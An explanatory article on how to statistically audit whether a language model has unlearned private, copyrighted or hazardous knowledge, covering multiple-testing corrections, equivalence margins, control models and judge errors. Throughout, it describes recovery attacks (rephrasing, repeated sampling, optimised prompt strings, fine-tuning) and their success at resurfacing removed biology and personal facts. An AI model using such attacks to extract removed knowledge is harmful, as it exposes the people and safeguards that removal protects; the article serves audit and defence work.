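# Correcting for many attacks and metrics when auditing whether an AI model has unlearned something

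## Unlearning audits and the error that repeated testing creates

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. The surest way to remove the knowledge is to take the relevant texts out of the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but for a large language model that costs far too much to do for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, for instance by training it to give the unwanted answers a lower probability. They aim for a model that behaves as though it had never seen the texts, and an unlearning audit checks whether they succeeded.

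### Who wants proof

Much of the demand comes from privacy law. In the European Union, people can ask a company to delete personal data that it processed unlawfully, and regulators can order the erasure of a training set or of the whole model, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained in its 2024 opinion on AI models. Under the same opinion, a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if there is sufficient evidence that nobody can extract personal data from it with reasonable means. The opinion mentions unlearning only in passing, but a developer who claims to have fully removed data from a model will presumably face the same standard.

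Other countries are moving the same way. In October 2026 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on ten large AI developers. The ICO conceded that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with the law. Developers must still give people an effective way to have their data erased, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. In India, the Delhi High Court ruled in May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the right to privacy. One of the lawyers Mishra (2026) interviewed for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* wanted AI companies to keep compliance records that others can audit.

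Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a company owes a person who requests deletion evidence that it happened. They scored eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: how well the model forgot, how much other ability it kept, whether outsiders could tell what it had forgotten, and whether the company could show that the deletion took place. No method met all four. The company would also compute this evidence about its own model, so a sceptical customer would still want someone else to check it.

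### What an audit does

The forget set is the facts or texts that the developer set out to remove. An auditor writes questions about them, puts these to the model and scores the answers. Most researchers test unlearning the same way. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% used a fixed set of questions on the forget set and another on material the model should keep.

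Plain questions catch only the crudest failures, because a model may withhold an answer that it still holds. Hence the recovery attacks, procedures that try to bring the removed knowledge back. Four kinds matter here:

- **Rephrased prompts** ask for the same fact in other words or by a roundabout route. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on.
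- **Repeated sampling** draws many random answers to one question, in case the removed fact turns up in some of them.
- **Optimised prompts** come from a computer search for a string of text that makes the removed answers more likely when it stands in front of the questions.
- **Further training** adjusts the model's weights on a few examples and then tests whether the old knowledge has returned.

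Attacks that train the model further can be very effective. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model answered 64.4% of the test questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after. Training it on five examples from outside the forget set raised its score to 62.4%.

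A score after an attack is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the model's own score before the attack. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, defines recovery as the score after an attack minus the score before it, and also reports the change on matched questions about retained material. This second comparison is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a general shift in the model for recovery. It doesn't show whether a model that had never seen the forget set would have gained as much from the same attack. Such a model could still answer some questions correctly, because some hint at their own answers and multiple-choice answers can be guessed.

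The better comparison is therefore a never-trained control, a comparable model trained without the forget set and given the same questions and attacks. Feng and colleagues call it the "retain model". Thaker and colleagues call this comparison the gold standard but say it is usually out of reach for large language models, since outsiders seldom have the training data and retraining is expensive. For now, this section assumes that the auditor has such a control.

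### One attack on one model

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor has 200 multiple-choice questions on the forget set, each with four options, and eight recovery attacks, two of each kind. The auditor runs each attack three times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it makes the same attack sample different answers or train on its examples in a different order. Four metrics score every run: whether the model gives the highest probability to the right option's letter, whether it does so for the right option's text, whether it writes the correct answer when given no options, and how a second model rates that written answer.

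This example uses a single result, from one rephrasing attack run with one seed and scored with the letter metric. The never-trained control can only guess, and gets 25% right. We treat that rate as known exactly, although a real control has noise of its own. The unlearned model gets 62 of the 200 questions right, or 31%. The difference is due to either a trace of the old knowledge or lucky guesses.

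The **null hypothesis** is the dull explanation, which the auditor keeps until the data make it hard to believe. Here it is that the unlearned model's true success rate under this attack is no higher than the control's 25%. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. Guessing on 200 questions yields 50 correct answers on average, and 62 or more about 3% of the time, so p is roughly 0.03. By a common convention the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when p is at most 0.05, which in this test means 61 correct answers or more. The result passes, narrowly. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. That would also depend on how plausible recovery was before the test.)

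A **false positive** is a finding of recovery where there was none. With a 0.05 threshold, this happens in about 5% of tests where the null hypothesis is true. A **false negative** is a failure to detect a real recovery. The test's **power** is its probability of detecting a real recovery, which depends on the recovery's size. If the attack truly raises the model's accuracy to 35%, the test detects the recovery about 92% of the time. If the true accuracy is 30%, the test detects it a little less than half the time, so 200 questions are too few to detect a five-point recovery reliably.

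A **confidence bound** is a limit on the true rate, calculated from the same data. The procedure for a 95% bound puts the limit on the correct side of the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. For 62 correct answers out of 200, the lower bound is about 26% and the upper bound about 37%. The data therefore support the claim that the attack recovers something, though perhaps very little, and they cannot rule out a recovery of ten points. Which bound matters depends on whether the audit has to show recovery or its absence.

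### Ninety-six results

The full audit produces 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 results. If the removal was perfect and the null hypothesis is true for all 96, how likely is it that at least one still crosses the 0.05 threshold?

A single test stays clear of a false positive with probability 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others, the probability that all m of them stay clear is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The probability of at least one false positive is what remains:

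1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

| Tests (m) | What they are | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one attack, one seed, one metric | 5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | all attacks, one seed, one metric | 34% | 0.4 |
| 24 | all attacks and seeds, one metric | 71% | 1.2 |
| 96 | everything | 99.3% | 4.8 |

An auditor who ran all 96 tests on a flawless removal and treated any p-value under 0.05 as proof of failure would almost certainly fail it. The last column is the number of tests times 0.05. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) contains the same calculation for 60 tests, where chance alone produces three findings on average.

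The 99.3% is too high for this audit, because its tests are not independent. All of them use the same 200 questions, and the four metrics score the same model after the same attack, so a chance run of correct answers that raises one metric will often raise another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated this effect by comparing four equally good models with each other, which takes six tests, 2,000 times. The formula gives 26.5% for six independent tests, but the simulated rate was 19.2%, because comparisons that share a model tend to err together. That is still nearly four times the nominal 5%.

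If all 96 results were copies of one another, the chance of at least one false positive would fall to 5%. The chance for the hypothetical audit lies somewhere between that and 99.3%, depending on how strongly the attacks, seeds and metrics are correlated. Dependence doesn't change the average of 4.8 false positives, but it makes them cluster, so that some audits of a perfect removal contain a dozen and others none. Several results that agree are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

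Statisticians have two standard measures of this kind of error across a family, which is a set of tests judged together. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines the **family-wise error rate** (FWER) as the probability of any false positive across all the comparisons. The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. Correction procedures keep one of these rates below a chosen level, mostly by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

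### Searching for a success, choosing a failure

Running fewer attacks would be a mistake, since a removal that withstands two attacks may fail against a third. The EDPB notes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model as vulnerable if at least one method works, after allowing the auditor to exhaust a broad range of methods with any prior knowledge available. This seems a sensible definition of vulnerability, because an attacker also needs only one method that works.

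(Correction: the last sentence above should read "As a definition of vulnerability this is common sense, since an attacker, too, needs only one way in.")

An auditor who keeps adding attacks, seeds and metrics until something crosses the threshold will eventually find a "recovery" by chance, even if the removal was perfect. This can happen to an honest auditor who forgets the attempts that failed. *Tacet* (2026) describes a programming language of the same name that records the tests an analyst runs, and simulates an analyst who leaves every unsuccessful test out of the record. When there are no real effects in the data, a variant of the false discovery rate climbs towards 1 as the number of tests grows.

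A developer has the opposite temptation, to report the most favourable of the same 96 results. Feng and colleagues ran one optimised-prompt attack on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model got 53.9% of the questions right when scored by the most probable answer letter and 26.3% when scored by what it wrote. The two metrics measure different things, so neither number is a fluke, but an auditor looking for a failure would quote the first and a developer would prefer the second. The choice of questions can also change the result. Qian and colleagues measured how much of its original accuracy a model lost through unlearning. For one method, the loss was 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together and 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

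Developers can also choose the random seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows, in experiments with image classifiers, that the measured success of unlearning can depend on the seed used to train the original model. Thaker and colleagues warn that when the test questions are public, developers can fit a method to those questions without removing much else.

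Selecting among results can help the developer just as it helped the auditor. In the earlier example, the attack truly lifts the model to 30%, but a single run misses this slightly more than half the time. If three seeds gave independent runs, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one came out clean, and the developer could publish that one. The usual remedy for an auditor's long search is to demand stronger evidence from each test, but that makes this problem worse because a leaky model passes more often when the threshold is higher.

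## Deciding whether the audit must show recovery or absence

The auditor can use the hypothetical audit to support either of two claims. A recovery claim is that at least one attack draws out more of the removed knowledge than it would from a control model never trained on it. An absence claim is that none of the eight attacks exceeds the control by more than a stated margin, which is the largest excess the auditor will treat as no recovery. Running more attacks makes a false recovery claim more likely but not a false absence claim, so the auditor has to choose a claim before correcting anything.

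In each case the null hypothesis is the opposite of the claim. An auditor has to reject "no attack works" to claim recovery and "some attack works" to claim absence, where "works" means recovering the margin or more. For now the audit has one seed and one metric, so there are eight tests, one per attack.

### Any attack or every attack

To claim recovery, an auditor needs only one successful test. If no attack really works, a single false positive among the eight tests therefore leads to a false claim. The chance of that is the 34% calculated earlier if the tests are independent, and it can never exceed 40%, the sum of the eight error rates. Statisticians call this a **union-intersection test** because the null hypothesis is an intersection (the first attack recovers nothing, and neither does any other), while the evidence against it is a union (at least one test finds recovery). To keep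 the overall error rate at 5%, the auditor must use a stricter threshold for each test, which in the simplest correction is 0.05 divided by eight.

In an **intersection-union test**, the auditor claims absence only if every attack's test passes. Each test has the null hypothesis "this attack recovers the margin or more" and passes if it rejects that hypothesis at the full 5% level. Suppose the absence claim is false because the third of eight attacks does recover the margin or more. The third test then passes at most 5% of the time, and all eight tests can't pass more often than the third does. So the chance of a false absence claim is at most 5%, however many attacks there are and however strongly their results are correlated.

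Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. (The usual citation is the 1982 journal version.) He also showed that the rule is not needlessly cautious, because under mild conditions the buyer's risk reaches 5% when the fabric just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. The equivalent for an audit is a model that leaks exactly the margin to one attack and nothing to the other seven. If it leaked that much to two independent attacks, the chance of missing both leaks would be only 0.25%.

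The proof works only if the model must pass every attack on every metric. If passing on any one of four metrics is enough to pass an attack, the developer gets four chances per attack, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

Some researchers dispute that a claim of recovery always needs a correction. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers should correct when they draw a conclusion about a joint null hypothesis, such as "no attack works", but not when they draw conclusions about individual hypotheses, even if they draw several from the same data. On this view, an auditor who wrote only "the third attack recovers something" could use the ordinary 0.05 threshold. That seems right if the client cares about the third attack in particular. But the client will usually read the sentence as "the removal failed", and would have read a success by any of the other seven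 attacks the same way, so the conclusion is a joint one and needs the correction.

### The price of "every"

The absence claim needs no correction, but an audit that requires it can easily fail a sound model. Suppose the removal is perfect and each test has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of showing that its attack stays below the margin. Eight independent tests would then all pass with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, so the audit would fail a perfect model more often than not. To pass such a model 80% of the time, the audit would need about 97% power in each test, since 0.972^8 is roughly 0.8. In the hypothetical audit, the attacks share the same 200 questions, so the tests will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that all eight pass is probably between 43% and 90%.

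The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) non-binding guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), covers both kinds of claim for trials that measure a drug's effect in several ways, called endpoints. For some drugs, success on any one endpoint is enough. For example, a burn treatment would be worth having if it either sped up wound closure or reduced scarring. In such cases, the FDA wants companies to control the chance of wrongly finding a benefit across all the endpoints together. It normally tolerates a 2.5% chance, half of what the hypothetical audit allows, and calculates that testing ten independent endpoints without a correction would raise this to about 22%.

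Other drugs have to succeed on every endpoint. For example, a migraine trial may have to show both that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom. The FDA sees no need for a correction in this case, because the drug can succeed in only one way. But it warns that requiring success on both endpoints lowers the trial's power. Two independent endpoints with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Some people have proposed making up for this by relaxing the threshold for each endpoint to 0.06 or 0.07. The FDA calls that unacceptable, because it may undermine the interpretation of each effect, and recommends a larger trial instead. It also advises companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two endpoints.

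A developer who wants a certificate of removal is in the same position as the migraine drug's maker, but with eight endpoints instead of two. The FDA's approach carries over well. The developer would keep each test at the 5% significance level and write more questions.

### Why finding nothing is not enough

An auditor can't save effort by running the recovery tests, correcting for their number and declaring the knowledge gone if nothing is significant, because the tests can miss real recoveries. The table shows how much more often this happens, for one attack on the multiple-choice questions, when the auditor divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

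| Tests corrected for | Correct answers needed | Chance of detecting a true rate of 30% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 47% | 92% |
| 8 | 67 | 16% | 70% |
| 96 | 72 | 4% | 41% |

After correcting for all 96 results, the auditor has less than an even chance of detecting an attack that lifts the model ten points above the control. A developer could therefore demand the strictest correction in the name of rigour, then present the lack of significant results as proof of removal.

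Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result. Comparing confidence intervals by eye is no better. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports overlapping intervals for several unlearning methods and notes that the overlap establishes neither equivalence nor the absence of differences.

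The mistake can also come from the choice of null hypothesis. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), for example, first tested whether an unlearned image classifier was statistically identical to a retrained one. This standard was too strict, because most of the tests could always tell the retrained reference from another model retrained on the same data with a different batch size, although both were valid. The paper then switched to the null hypothesis "unlearning was effective", meaning that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original, and treated a method as passing if the test didn't reject this. One of four unlearning methods passed. The new test handles retrained models correctly, but a method now passes by default, and with few enough samples almost any method would pass.

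### Testing for absence directly

An auditor can't show statistically that recovery is exactly zero, but can show that it is smaller than the margin by rejecting the null hypothesis that it is at least as large as the margin. This is called **equivalence testing**. In its usual form, two one-sided tests, the researcher sets a lower and an upper limit and must reject both "the true difference is at or below the lower limit" and "the true difference is at or above the upper limit". An absence claim needs only the upper test, because a model that scores below the control may have some other problem but hasn't recovered anything.

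With a margin of five points, the null hypothesis is that the attack lifts the model to 30% or more. At a true rate of exactly 30%, the model gets 48 or fewer of the 200 questions right about 3.6% of the time, and 49 or fewer slightly more than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore claim absence only at 48 correct answers or fewer, which is below the average of 50 from guessing. A perfect removal would pass this one test about 41% of the time, and would almost never pass eight independent tests like it.

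A ten-point margin raises the chance of passing each test to about 92%. With the five-point margin, the audit would need roughly 1,000 questions per attack to pass a perfect model 80% of the time.

For a single attack, then, 61 or more correct answers support a recovery claim and 48 or fewer support an absence claim. Anything from 49 to 60 supports neither, and the auditor should report it as undecided. (A result can also support both a real difference and a negligible one. The 62 correct answers in the earlier example had an upper bound of about 37%, so they would show some recovery and also rule out a recovery of 15 points.)

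Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) handled an undecided result well in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They compared several ways of choosing which weights to change when an image classifier unlearns a class of pictures, and set an equivalence margin of five points in either direction beforehand. On a dataset with ten classes, the differences in recovery were small enough to count as equivalent. On a harder dataset, most comparisons under the same attack showed neither equivalence nor a difference. The researchers called these inconclusive and calculated that settling them would take about 40 classes, four times as many as they had tested.

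*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) makes the opposite of the usual error by treating a failure to establish equivalence as evidence against it. The paper tested whether unlearning had returned language models to the behaviour of the original models, with limits of 0.1 either way on a scale from 0 to 1. One metric averaged 1.0 for the original model and 0.979 for the unlearned one, well inside the limits. The test still did not establish equivalence, and the paper incorrectly reported that equivalence was "rejected".

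### Who should set the margin

Drug regulators have decades of experience with margins, because companies often have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the case of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The clinical judgment was that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin was set at 1.05 points, half of the lower bound. The trial had to rule out a death rate higher than streptokinase's by more than this margin. It ruled this out, and reteplase reached the market.

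Half would be a strange margin for unlearning, because a model that kept half of its hazardous knowledge would hardly count as cleaned. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) similarly rejects margins that are simply a fraction of the existing drug's effect, unless the company considers what losing that fraction would mean for patients.

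Lakens and the EMA disagree about what to do when a sensible margin would need an impractically large study. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin should set it at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. The EMA considers it bad practice to pick a margin because it is achievable, and would rather the company admit that it can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. The EMA is clearly right for an audit, because under Lakens's rule an auditor who wrote fewer questions would get a wider margin, making the test easier for the developer to pass.

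The margin should depend on how much harm a leak of that size would do. If the forget set is 10,000 private phone numbers, a recovery rate of 1.5% exposes 150 people. A gain of a few points on multiple-choice biology questions might make no practical difference. Habbati and colleagues based their five-point margin mainly on the variation between random seeds, which indicates how precise the measurements were but not how much harm a leak would do.

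So neither the developer nor an auditor paid by the developer should set the margin. A privacy regulator could set it for personal data, and biosecurity specialists could set it for dangerous biology. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives where clinical evidence is sparse. It also strongly discourages changing a margin retrospectively, because it is hard to show convincingly that the change wasn't based on the data.

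### No recoveries in 200 questions

Now suppose that the removed facts are phone numbers, which nobody could guess, so that the control's success rate is practically zero. The first attack recovers none of 200. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/n when none of n patients has had the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that observed no cases of a suspected side effect, since such a trial can't show that the drug never causes it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and finds that an upper bound of 1% on the failure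 rate requires 299 prompts with no failures.

If all eight attacks recover nothing, each has an upper bound of 1.5%. By the same intersection-union argument as before, the largest of these bounds is a valid 95% bound on the highest true rate among the eight, without any correction. The bound for the attack with the highest true rate is too low at most 5% of the time. The largest bound is at least as high as that one, so it is also too low at most 5% of the time.

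The shortcut gives a single limit for the whole list. If one attack recovers ten of the 200 numbers and the other seven recover none, the largest bound is about 8.3%, and the auditor can claim only that limit for each of the eight attacks. To give each attack its own guarantee, with all eight holding together 95% of the time, the auditor has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. With an equal split, each attack that recovered nothing gets a bound of 1 − 0.00625^(1/200), or about 2.5%.

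An auditor can also merge the attacks into one measure. The FDA allows this in drug trials and calls it a composite endpoint. A heart trial, for example, may count any patient who has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies. The audit would count a phone number as recovered if any of the eight attacks recovers it. If the attacks recover none of the 200 numbers, the 95% upper bound on the share that at least one attack can recover is 1.5%. This is a stronger result than a limit on the best single attack. Merging wouldn't work for the multiple-choice questions, because eight independent guesses include at least one correct answer about 90% of the time.

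All these bounds assume that the 200 questions are a random sample from the forget set, that their outcomes are independent and that the scorer misses no recoveries. If the scorer is a second model that catches only half of the recoveries, the 1.5% bound doubles to 3%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for scoring errors. They certify a model by rejecting the null hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above a tolerance. They use a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the scoring model misses failures and raises false alarms, then adjust the passing threshold for those errors and for the uncertainty of the estimates.

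### Weak attacks and untested attacks

A badly run attack recovers nothing from any model. In a recovery audit this means the auditor misses a finding, but in an absence audit it produces a false pass. The FDA makes the same point about drug trials, where sloppiness can make a trial fail if it aims to show a difference, but wrongly succeed if it aims to show that two drugs are similar.

A sensible safeguard is to try each attack first on a model that still holds the knowledge, such as one trained only to refuse the questions. If the attack recovers nothing there, the auditor can learn nothing from it about the audited model. The auditor also needs to know how often the attack appears to succeed on a safe model. In an example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one ninth of what they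 were. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would cut those odds only to two thirds.

An absence claim covers only the attacks the auditor ran, at the strength the auditor used. In the experiments by Habbati and colleagues, the unlearned classifiers never gave the removed label on the ten-class dataset, so an audit of their answers alone would have found a recovery rate of 0%. The researchers then built a template of the removed class from the classifiers' internal representations of five example pictures. Using the template, they identified about 93% of other pictures of that class, compared with 41.5% in a model retrained without the class. An absence claim should therefore list every attack and its strength, such as the number of samples drawn or training examples used.

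## Measuring what a model that never knew the facts would score

In the hypothetical audit so far, the never-trained control could only guess, so it scored exactly 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Real models often score higher, because a model that was never trained on the forget set may still answer some questions correctly from ordinary biology learned elsewhere, or by ruling out three implausible options.

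Suppose a control model that never knew the facts would get 32% of the questions right, and that the removal was perfect, so the unlearned model's true rate is also 32%. An auditor who tests against 25% will find "recovery" in a single test about 70% of the time. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by eight lowers this to about 35% per attack, although the correction was supposed to keep the chance of any false finding across all eight attacks below 5%. Dividing by 96 leaves about 13% per test. Adding questions makes false findings more likely. With 1,000 questions, a test corrected for all 96 results would report recovery more than 90% of the time.

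Corrections for multiple testing can't fix a wrong baseline, because they only protect against chance findings. The unlearned model really does beat the 25% baseline, but so would a model that had never seen the forget set. The baseline's error is constant, so more data only makes the result look more significant.

A wrong baseline also undermines claims that the knowledge is absent. The perfect model would usually pass with a ten-point margin above the true 32%, but only about 1% of the time with a five-point margin above the assumed 25%. If the auditor sets the baseline too high, the audit can miss a real leak.

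### Guesses and clues

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the hypothetical audit. They trained a small language model on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They then used four unlearning methods to make the model forget two of the authors, and attacked each resulting model with eight kinds of prompt. The prompts included role-play, claims of special authority and encyclopaedia entries to complete. A second model wrote the prompts and reworded the ones that failed. A third model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

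Applying eight attacks to each of 40 questions gave 320 tests per unlearning method. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.8% for the most resistant method to 84.3% for the least resistant. It was 87.5% for what the paper calls the unprotected base model, evidently the model before unlearning. Judging by these numbers, unlearning achieved very little.

But Gupta and colleagues don't report running the attacks on a model that had never seen the two authors. One of their other metrics already relies on such a model, so the comparison was probably within reach. Without it, the success rates have no zero point. A sensible measure of how much came back is

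(rate after unlearning − control's rate) ÷ (rate before unlearning − control's rate)

The most resistant method would have left 81% of the removable knowledge recoverable if the control's rate were 10%, but only 16% if that rate were 70%, which would make the method look rather good.

A rate of 70% may be too high, but the control would surely have scored well above zero. In the paper's main example of a leak, the unlearned model was asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. It answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait", and the judge gave it a perfect score. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", and Kuwait City is the capital, so a model that had never heard of this author would probably say the same. Another successful attack got a model to state that Basil is male. In a third, the model was asked how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work, and it replied that he explores identity and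 inclusivity.

Some of the leaks are clearly real. One model repeated word for word a long sentence that nobody could have guessed, about how an author's style drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. So the experiment shows that knowledge survived unlearning, but it can't show how much.

### Errors by the automated judge

A human annotator checked ten of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms. In one, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The judge scored this reply 0.739, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

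This is probably because the wrong answer used almost the same sentence as the right one. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly (0.924) with a standard measure of word overlap. That correlation counts partly against the judge, because a wrong answer worded almost like the right one scores well on both.

The cutoff also misclassified an answer that plainly gave away the fact. It scored 0.190, just below the threshold, and so counted as a failed attack. A reply that the model had no details about the person scored only slightly lower, at 0.150. The paper acknowledges that ten hand-picked answers are too few to estimate the judge's error rates.

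Those error rates matter because they change the measured success rate in a predictable way. Feng, Shen and colleagues, whose correction for scoring errors came up earlier, start from this relation:

measured rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true rate

If a judge catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 20% of harmless answers, a perfect removal will show a 20% attack success rate, and a true rate of 10% will show up as 27%.

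Their remedy, adjusting the pass mark using human-labelled answers, requires many labels when the permitted leak is small. To certify a true rate below 5% with this judge, the measured rate would have to be below 23.5% minus an allowance for uncertainty about the judge. If people had labelled 100 harmless answers, the allowance would be about six points, however many other answers the judge scored. The pass mark would then be about 17%, and a perfect removal would usually fail because its measured rate would be about 20%. Giving it an even chance of passing would take more than 300 labelled harmless answers.

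The other remedy is to let the same judge score the control. The false alarms then appear in both rates and cancel when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

measured difference = (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true difference

With this judge, a true difference of ten points would show up as seven, so the auditor should shrink the margin in the same proportion. The judge's errors cancel only if it makes them equally often on both models, but a model that confidently invents answers gives it more chances for a false alarm than one that refuses. The auditor should therefore have people label answers from both models without telling them which model wrote which.

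### Information supplied by the attack

Attacks can also teach a model things it never knew. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors, then tested it on held-out questions, which they say concerned different people. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though training on some authors should reveal nothing about the others.

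Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Perhaps the correct options share a stylistic feature that the model learned to spot. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have concluded that the model had recovered the facts.

Optimised prompts raise a similar problem. An earlier attack placed a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of each question and reached nearly 55% accuracy on a hazardous-biology test with just under 1,300 questions. The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token could carry about 15 bits of information and the whole string about 1,500. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the correct answers would take

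1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the string was long enough to hold all the answers the model got right, which means its length doesn't rule out smuggled answers. But the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and those could not have revealed the answers to the other 1,290.

Feng and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test, then optimised a string against this model using seven of the questions. When they put the string in front of the questions for the original model, which hadn't memorised the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

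They conclude that the string injected knowledge. It could also have helped the original model use biology it already knew, or made it better at multiple-choice questions in general. Optimising a string against a model that hadn't memorised the test would help distinguish these explanations. Whichever explanation is right, the result is a warning for auditors, because the original model had not unlearned anything and so its 14-point gain can't have been the recovery of removed knowledge.

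Feng and colleagues recommend giving each attack an "injection budget", a disclosed limit on how much information it may add. This would be useful, but they admit that their ways of measuring that information are rough. Running the same attack on a control measures the effect of the added information directly.

When an attack optimises a string against the unlearned model, the auditor should repeat the whole search against the control, with the same number of steps and the same example questions. If the auditor only replays the original string on the control, the control has an unfair advantage because nobody tuned the string to break it. Replaying the string is still a worthwhile extra check, since a string that contains the answers may well help both models. If an attack draws many samples from the unlearned model, the auditor should draw the same number from the control, because extra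 samples also give the control more chances to guess correctly.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) taught image generators to forget a class of images, then compared how quickly further training restored it with how quickly models retrained without the class learned it. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model was slower than the retrained one, which suggests that the removal worked. On photographs of faces, it was faster, which suggests that the old knowledge was still there. Without the retrained models, they could have reported only that both unlearned generators relearned the class.

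### Repairing a broken model

Further training can also raise scores by repairing damage that unlearning did to the rest of the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods and trained most of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set. One method, Adaptive-RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous material, but it also damaged ordinary computer security knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on questions testing that knowledge fell from 75% to 30%, and the further training brought it back to 75%.

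In this case the hazardous knowledge came back as well. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26.9% to 68.7%, almost the original 69.8%, so most of that knowledge had probably survived. A different method left another model, Zephyr, close to random guessing on everything, including general knowledge. The same training raised its accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points. Some of that gain probably came from repairing the model's general abilities, but the forget-set score alone can't show how much.

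Suppose the control in the hypothetical audit scores 32% both before and after further training. The unlearned model is broken and picks letters at random, so it scores 25%. Training repairs it and raises its score to 32%. It now performs no better than the control, which never saw the forget set, but its gain of seven points looks like recovery because the control gained nothing. The auditor should therefore compare the two models' scores after the attack, not their gains.

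### How much harmless models differ

A control is only one of many models that the developer could have trained without the forget set. A different random seed or batch size would have produced a slightly different model, which is why the strictest tests in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* rejected even properly retrained image classifiers.

Allowing a small difference didn't solve the problem. When the paper repeated one test with a tolerance, the test still flagged every time a model properly retrained for half as many steps, and 40% of the time one properly retrained with another batch size. It flagged pruning, a crude unlearning method, only 10% of the time, which made pruning look more like proper retraining than either of the retrained models.

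The paper solves this by switching the null hypothesis, as described earlier, and using a three-sample test that also includes the original model. The test measures the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model and from the original by comparing the similarity of outputs within each model and between models. The unlearned model fails only if it is significantly closer to the original than to the retrained model. With this test, both harmlessly retrained models always passed and pruning always failed.

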